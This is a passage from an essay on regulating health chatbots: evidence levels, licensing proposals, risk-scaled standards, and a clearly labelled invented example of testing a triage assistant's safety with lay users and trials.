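| EU Class IIa and above | Clinical evaluation that an outside body reviews | 2, with an argument for benefit |
| Great Britain, Class I | The maker's own declaration | 1 to 2, without outside review |
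| NICE standards (voluntary) | Evidence of effectiveness and cost | Up to 5 and 6 |
| California's AB 489 | None | None |
| Utah's pilot | Doctors' checks on the first renewals | 2 |

Regulators do not need level 5 evidence for every product. A trial that measures patient outcomes would be excessive for software that reminds people to book a vaccination, and evidence of accuracy may be enough when a clinician checks every result. But regulators often accept level 2 evidence for advice given directly to patients as well.

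The gap at level 3, the effect on what the patient understands, is the easiest to close. Device makers already run usability tests with lay users, but these mainly show whether people can operate a product and follow its instructions. No mandatory rule in the table requires developers in every case to show that people make better decisions with a chatbot than with whatever they would otherwise use. Researchers can test this without patients, as they did in the Oxford trial.

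## How much evidence to demand for each kind of advice

Because the law doesn't fill this gap, researchers, doctors' groups and companies have proposed their own standards. They disagree about how much evidence developers should have to provide before release, and about who is harmed by the delay.

### User tests and trials before release

Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford trial, want developers to test chatbots with real users before releasing them for health care. The tests would start with written scenarios and move to more realistic conditions once people do well with the chatbots. They would not have to measure anyone's health.

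Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto made a broader complaint in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, they wrote that much of the research measures algorithms on past or tightly controlled data, and that funding may reward novelty over careful study of clinical effects. The newsletter Dose of AI (2026) turned this into a demand for randomised trials. Wiens and Goldenberg's argument shows that somebody has to measure the effect on patients, but not that this has to happen before release.

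High accuracy is not enough to show that a system will help patients. Computer-aided detection did well on test sets but found no more cancers in US practice, and AI Consult improved treatment plans in Kenya without clearly reducing treatment failure. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *AI in Healthcare* (2026) that benchmarks can filter out really bad systems but can't identify good ones.

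The usual objection is that trials are too slow for software that changes every few months. Stanford Medicine (2025) contrasts AI tools with pills and implants, which stay the same after approval and supposedly work the same way in everyone. (Drugs actually affect people very differently, which is one reason they need trials.)

The two best-known trials suggest that collecting the data isn't the slow part. Bean and colleagues gathered 2,400 responses in less than eight weeks, between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and their paper appeared almost 16 months later. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in about 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Planning and ethics approval take time too, but a developer could give its results to a regulator long before a journal publishes them. The objection is much stronger for rare outcomes such as deaths, which need very large trials.

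### Licensing a model like a doctor

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, asked whether it was time to license AI the way states license clinicians. They noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, while a language model can take on many different tasks.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel worked out a detailed version in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which *JAMA* published in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

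1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams. It has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
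4. The licence runs out after a year or two, and somebody monitors the AI in the meantime.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal, according to Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026). Like the FDA, they argue that nobody could test every possible interaction before release. In *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices* (2026), Ong, Ning and colleagues agree that device rules have limits for language models, and they propose international research on regulation as the remedy.

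Supporters of licensing disagree about what to license. The Bressman proposal would give the developer a licence for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*. Bergman would license a model for use in a particular setting, because the clinical risk arises there. The evidence favours Bergman, since products did worse in the NOHARM study than the models they were built on, and hospitals needed very different thresholds for the same sepsis alarm.

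The exam would exclude almost no models, since leading models already score close to the maximum. Exam scores also didn't predict how well users did in the Oxford trial.

Supervised practice would provide much better evidence, but it tests the model and the supervisor together. In a randomised trial in cardiology, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5% of the answers from Google's AMIE. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists usually caught them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. A licensing board would learn little about how the model would do alone if it counted only the errors the supervisor missed, so it would have to record the model's advice before the supervisor corrected it.

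Supporters can fairly reply that nobody runs a trial before letting a new doctor see patients. We accept this because we have long experience of what happens to the patients of people who pass medical exams and finish medical training. We have no such experience with language models, so a licensing board can find out whether a model is incompetent without measuring patient outcomes, but it has to measure them to find out whether patients are better off.

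Much depends on who runs the board. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would create a board of technologists and clinicians and guarantee applicants a final decision within 90 days. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market. An earlier version, the institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), would forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human incumbents. It is reasonable to worry that a board of doctors would protect those interests, but the two-thirds rule would let just over a third of the members block a restriction after reports of serious harm.

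### Evidence scaled to risk

Many of those who responded to the FDA's August paper want the evidence required to depend on the risk. The American Medical Association called for "risk-based oversight". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, in effect called for the same thing.

The AMA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce can easily agree on the principle because it doesn't specify any amount of evidence. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wrote in an op-ed about Utah's prescribing pilot that physicians must trust that AI systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before use in care, as Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide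 evidence reliable enough to support a review. Shadow deployment of a triage chatbot can't show whether patients would follow its advice, so the two organisations could easily disagree about whether it is enough evidence for a real product.

The Chamber's most useful point is its objection to testing for "generalized" competence. It wants developers to show instead how well a product does each task it is meant for, where it fails, and what would limit the damage. ChatGPT Health's uneven results across emergencies support this approach. Applied consistently, though, it would require far more evidence for a chatbot that answers questions about any symptom than for one that deals only with rashes, and some of the Chamber's members may not like that.

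Vague rules also cause delay. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" while companies wait for the FDA to clarify what it will need. A demanding numerical standard might get products to patients sooner than a lenient, vague one.

### The cost of delay

Bergman makes the most concrete case for speed. Patients of the rural clinic now wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor. Helping the remaining doctors work faster can't close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, so in his view only AI that works with little or no supervision would add real capacity. He doesn't conclude that anyone should skip the tests. But his plan has a weakness, because it relies on the AI handing serious cases to a human when the clinic already has too few doctors.

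Delay does have a cost, and a rough calculation shows when it outweighs the cost of releasing something harmful. Suppose a chatbot would be in use for three years, and testing it first would take six months. If it works, it does one unit of good a month. If it doesn't, it does one unit of harm a month, and nobody notices for the whole three years. Let p be the probability that it works. Releasing it now beats testing first if

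36p − 36(1 − p) > 30p

which means that p has to be above 86%. If monitoring would expose the harm within a year, the second term becomes 12(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 67%. So the people who want speed have a good case when they can show that a product probably helps and that they would quickly find out if it didn't. For false reassurance, nobody can currently show the second of these.

The calculation leaves out a third option, which is to release the chatbot to a random half of its users and study both halves, so that some people get the benefit during the test.

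Supporters of speed also point out that hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots about their health. If people would otherwise ask an untested general chatbot, keeping a better product off the market leaves them with the worse one. But wide use doesn't show that the advice is good, just as the popularity of computer-aided detection didn't show that it found cancers. The sensible response is to require the same evidence for the same advice, however the product is labelled.

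### An illustrative standard

The table illustrates one way to quantify how much evidence to require at each level of risk. No regulator has adopted it. It assumes that no clinician checks the advice before the patient sees it.

| What the chatbot does | Minimum tests | Comparator | Is a trial needed? | What stops release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a term or result | Clinicians check several hundred answers to real questions; lay users show what they understood | The leaflet or web page people would otherwise read | No, but the lay-user test should be randomised | Users understand less than with the comparator, or feel reassured about a result that needs urgent action |
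| Advises how soon to seek care | At least 300 independent emergencies; a randomised lay-user test; supervised use by patients | What users would otherwise do, usually web search | Yes, measuring what people with real symptoms do and what happens to them | The rate of missed emergencies could be 1% or more, or users with emergencies may delay more than the margin allows |
| Advises a treatment or dose | Tests for each drug or condition, including cases with a vital fact missing; a lay-user test of the dose people would take; a period when clinicians approve every answer | The clinician who would normally decide | Yes, with patient outcomes, for each condition claimed | More serious harm than the margin allows, or any dose given without the facts it depends on |
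| Acts without a clinician | Everything required for treatment advice, plus at least 3,000 checked actions of each kind and tests of how it handles errors | The same service run by clinicians | Yes, with patient outcomes and a safety margin | A dangerous action in the checks, or an action that nobody can trace and, where possible, reverse |

The most directive advice a chatbot gives in ordinary use should determine its row.

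Explanations don't need a trial with patient outcomes because they mostly affect understanding, which researchers can measure directly and cheaply. A trial of advice on urgency can rely partly on whether people with emergencies reach care in time, as a surrogate for their health outcomes. Other research has shown that early treatment helps with heart attacks and strokes, so the missing evidence is mainly about what people do after getting the advice.

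Advice about doses needs its own trials, even when the drug is known to work. Drug trials show that insulin works when clinicians set the dose and follow the patient, but not that patients can safely change the dose on a chatbot's advice. A trial of that advice has to count dangerous falls in blood sugar as well as better readings.

If none of 3,000 checked actions is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the true rate of dangerous actions. That limit may still be too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose and lower than necessary for a skin cream, so the number of actions checked should vary with the drug.

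A developer could reasonably ask for lighter requirements if a clinician approves every answer, but it would first have to show that the clinicians catch the model's errors. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that clinicians are already stretched too thin to audit every output.

### A worked file: 775 emergencies

Suppose a company has built a triage assistant for adults in the United States who are at home with a new symptom. The company claims that users will choose the right level of care more often than people using web search, and that the share of people with emergencies who wait will be at most 5 percentage points higher among users than among people using web search. The results below are invented.

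The company first tests the model alone. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the company can test it on 300 independent emergency cases with no misses, about 475 with at most one, or about 775 with at most three. A model that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but a better model is more likely to pass the larger ones.

| True rate of missed emergencies | 300 cases, no misses | 475 cases, at most 1 | 775 cases, at most 3 |
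|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% pass | 92% pass | 99% pass |
| 0.2% | 55% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A company with a good model should therefore pay for the largest test, and it has to choose the size before it starts. If the company began with 300 cases, extended the test to 475 after a miss and then to 775 after another, a model that misses 1% of emergencies would have about a 10% chance of passing at some point, instead of the 5% it would have with a fixed size.

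The company chooses 775 emergency cases, each of which has to come from a different patient. If 2% of conversations were emergencies, physicians would have to review nearly 39,000 conversations to find enough. The company uses calls to a nurse line where 10% of callers had an emergency, so physicians have to review only 7,750. Physicians who haven't seen the model's answers use the hospital records to decide which calls were emergencies.

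The model misses two of the 775 patients, so its true miss rate is probably below about 0.8%, and it passes. The two patients had different diseases. If both had been among, say, 20 people with diabetic ketoacidosis, the miss rate for that disease could have been as high as 28%, and the overall result would not have shown it.

### The lay-user test, where the file should fail

Next, the company recruits 3,200 adults, including older people and people who left school early. Each watches a short video of one of 40 cases, 16 of them emergencies, and uses either the assistant or web search to decide what to do.

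| Right decisions | Assistant | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 442 of 640 (69%) | 486 of 640 (76%) |
| Other cases | 454 of 960 (47%) | 314 of 960 (33%) |
| All cases | 896 of 1,600 (56%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) |

The bottom row shows that people made more right decisions with the assistant, and the 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But 31% of the assistant's users chose to wait in an emergency, compared with 24% of people using web search. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 2 to 12 points. The model itself missed only two emergencies in 775, but the company had promised that the difference between users would be no more than 5 points, so the file should fail here.

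Marketing staff might propose changing the claim to "helps people make better decisions about when to seek care", which the bottom row supports. The company fixed its margin in advance to prevent this kind of change. The assistant did well mainly by persuading people with minor complaints to stay at home, but it also persuaded some people with emergencies to do so.

The transcripts show that the assistant often named a harmless cause in its first reply before asking its questions, and some users stopped reading there. The developers change it so that it asks a fixed set of questions before it says anything reassuring, an approach that Google's SymptomAI study supports.

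This is a new version, so it has to repeat the earlier tests. It misses one of 775 emergencies in a second set that an outside group had kept and the developers had never seen. In a second lay-user test with new participants and new cases, 22% of its users wait in an emergency, compared with 24% of web searchers. The interval runs from 7 points fewer to 3 points more, so the assistant passes. The company has to report both tests, because if it kept producing new versions until one passed and reported only that one, that version might have passed by luck.

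### Supervised use, the trial and monitoring

The assistant now needs to be tested with real patients. Included Health (2026), the US company that is running a trial with Google, has described a useful example. Its own assistant sorted questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and passed higher-risk situations to clinicians. The company offered it to half of its patients for seven weeks, and staff reviewed every clinical interaction daily. Unnecessary handoffs for standard questions fell by 65%. The company reports a high level of safety, but its announcement gives no count of missed emergencies.

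For the first 1,000 conversations in the invented file, a nurse reads each answer before the patient does, because a daily review would come too late to help someone having a heart attack. About 20 of these patients would have an emergency, which is too few to measure how often the model misses one. The nurses are there to find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as users who describe a relative's symptoms as their own.

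In the trial, the company randomly shows each new user either the assistant or ordinary search results. With the 5-point margin, it needs about 1,000 emergencies and 50,000 users in each group. At 2,000 consenting users a day, recruitment takes 50 days. The company doesn't update the assistant during the trial, and it uses hospital and death records to follow people who stop replying.

- Among a random sample of 2,000 users in each group, 61% sought the right level of care with the assistant and 55% with search.
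- Among people with emergencies, 19.0% waited with the assistant and 20.0% with search. The interval runs from 4.5 points fewer to 2.5 points more, which is within the margin.
- Among people without an emergency, 5.2% went to an emergency department with the assistant and 4.5% with search. The company had set a limit of one extra visit per 100 people, and the top of the interval is just below it.
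- Serious illness or death that earlier care could probably have prevented affected 30 people with the assistant and 34 with search.

The company can release the assistant to the general public with its original claim. It can't advertise that the assistant saves lives, because the last result is compatible with anything from about half as many serious cases to 44% more. If the true reduction were 12%, confirming it would take about 1.6 million people in each group. A very large company could reach that number by continuing to randomise users after release, but a small one probably never will.

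The company releases the assistant gradually and has clinicians review 1,000 emergency conversations a week. It will return to the previous version if four or more contain dangerous advice. In week 20, the supplier updates the underlying model. The assistant passes the automatic tests, but the reviewers find five dangerous answers.

The company should go back to the previous version that day, even though the alarm may be false. A limit of four produces about one false alarm a year. But if the rate has risen to 5 in 1,000 and the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, waiting another week would mean dangerous advice for about seven people with emergencies, instead of one or two with the previous version.
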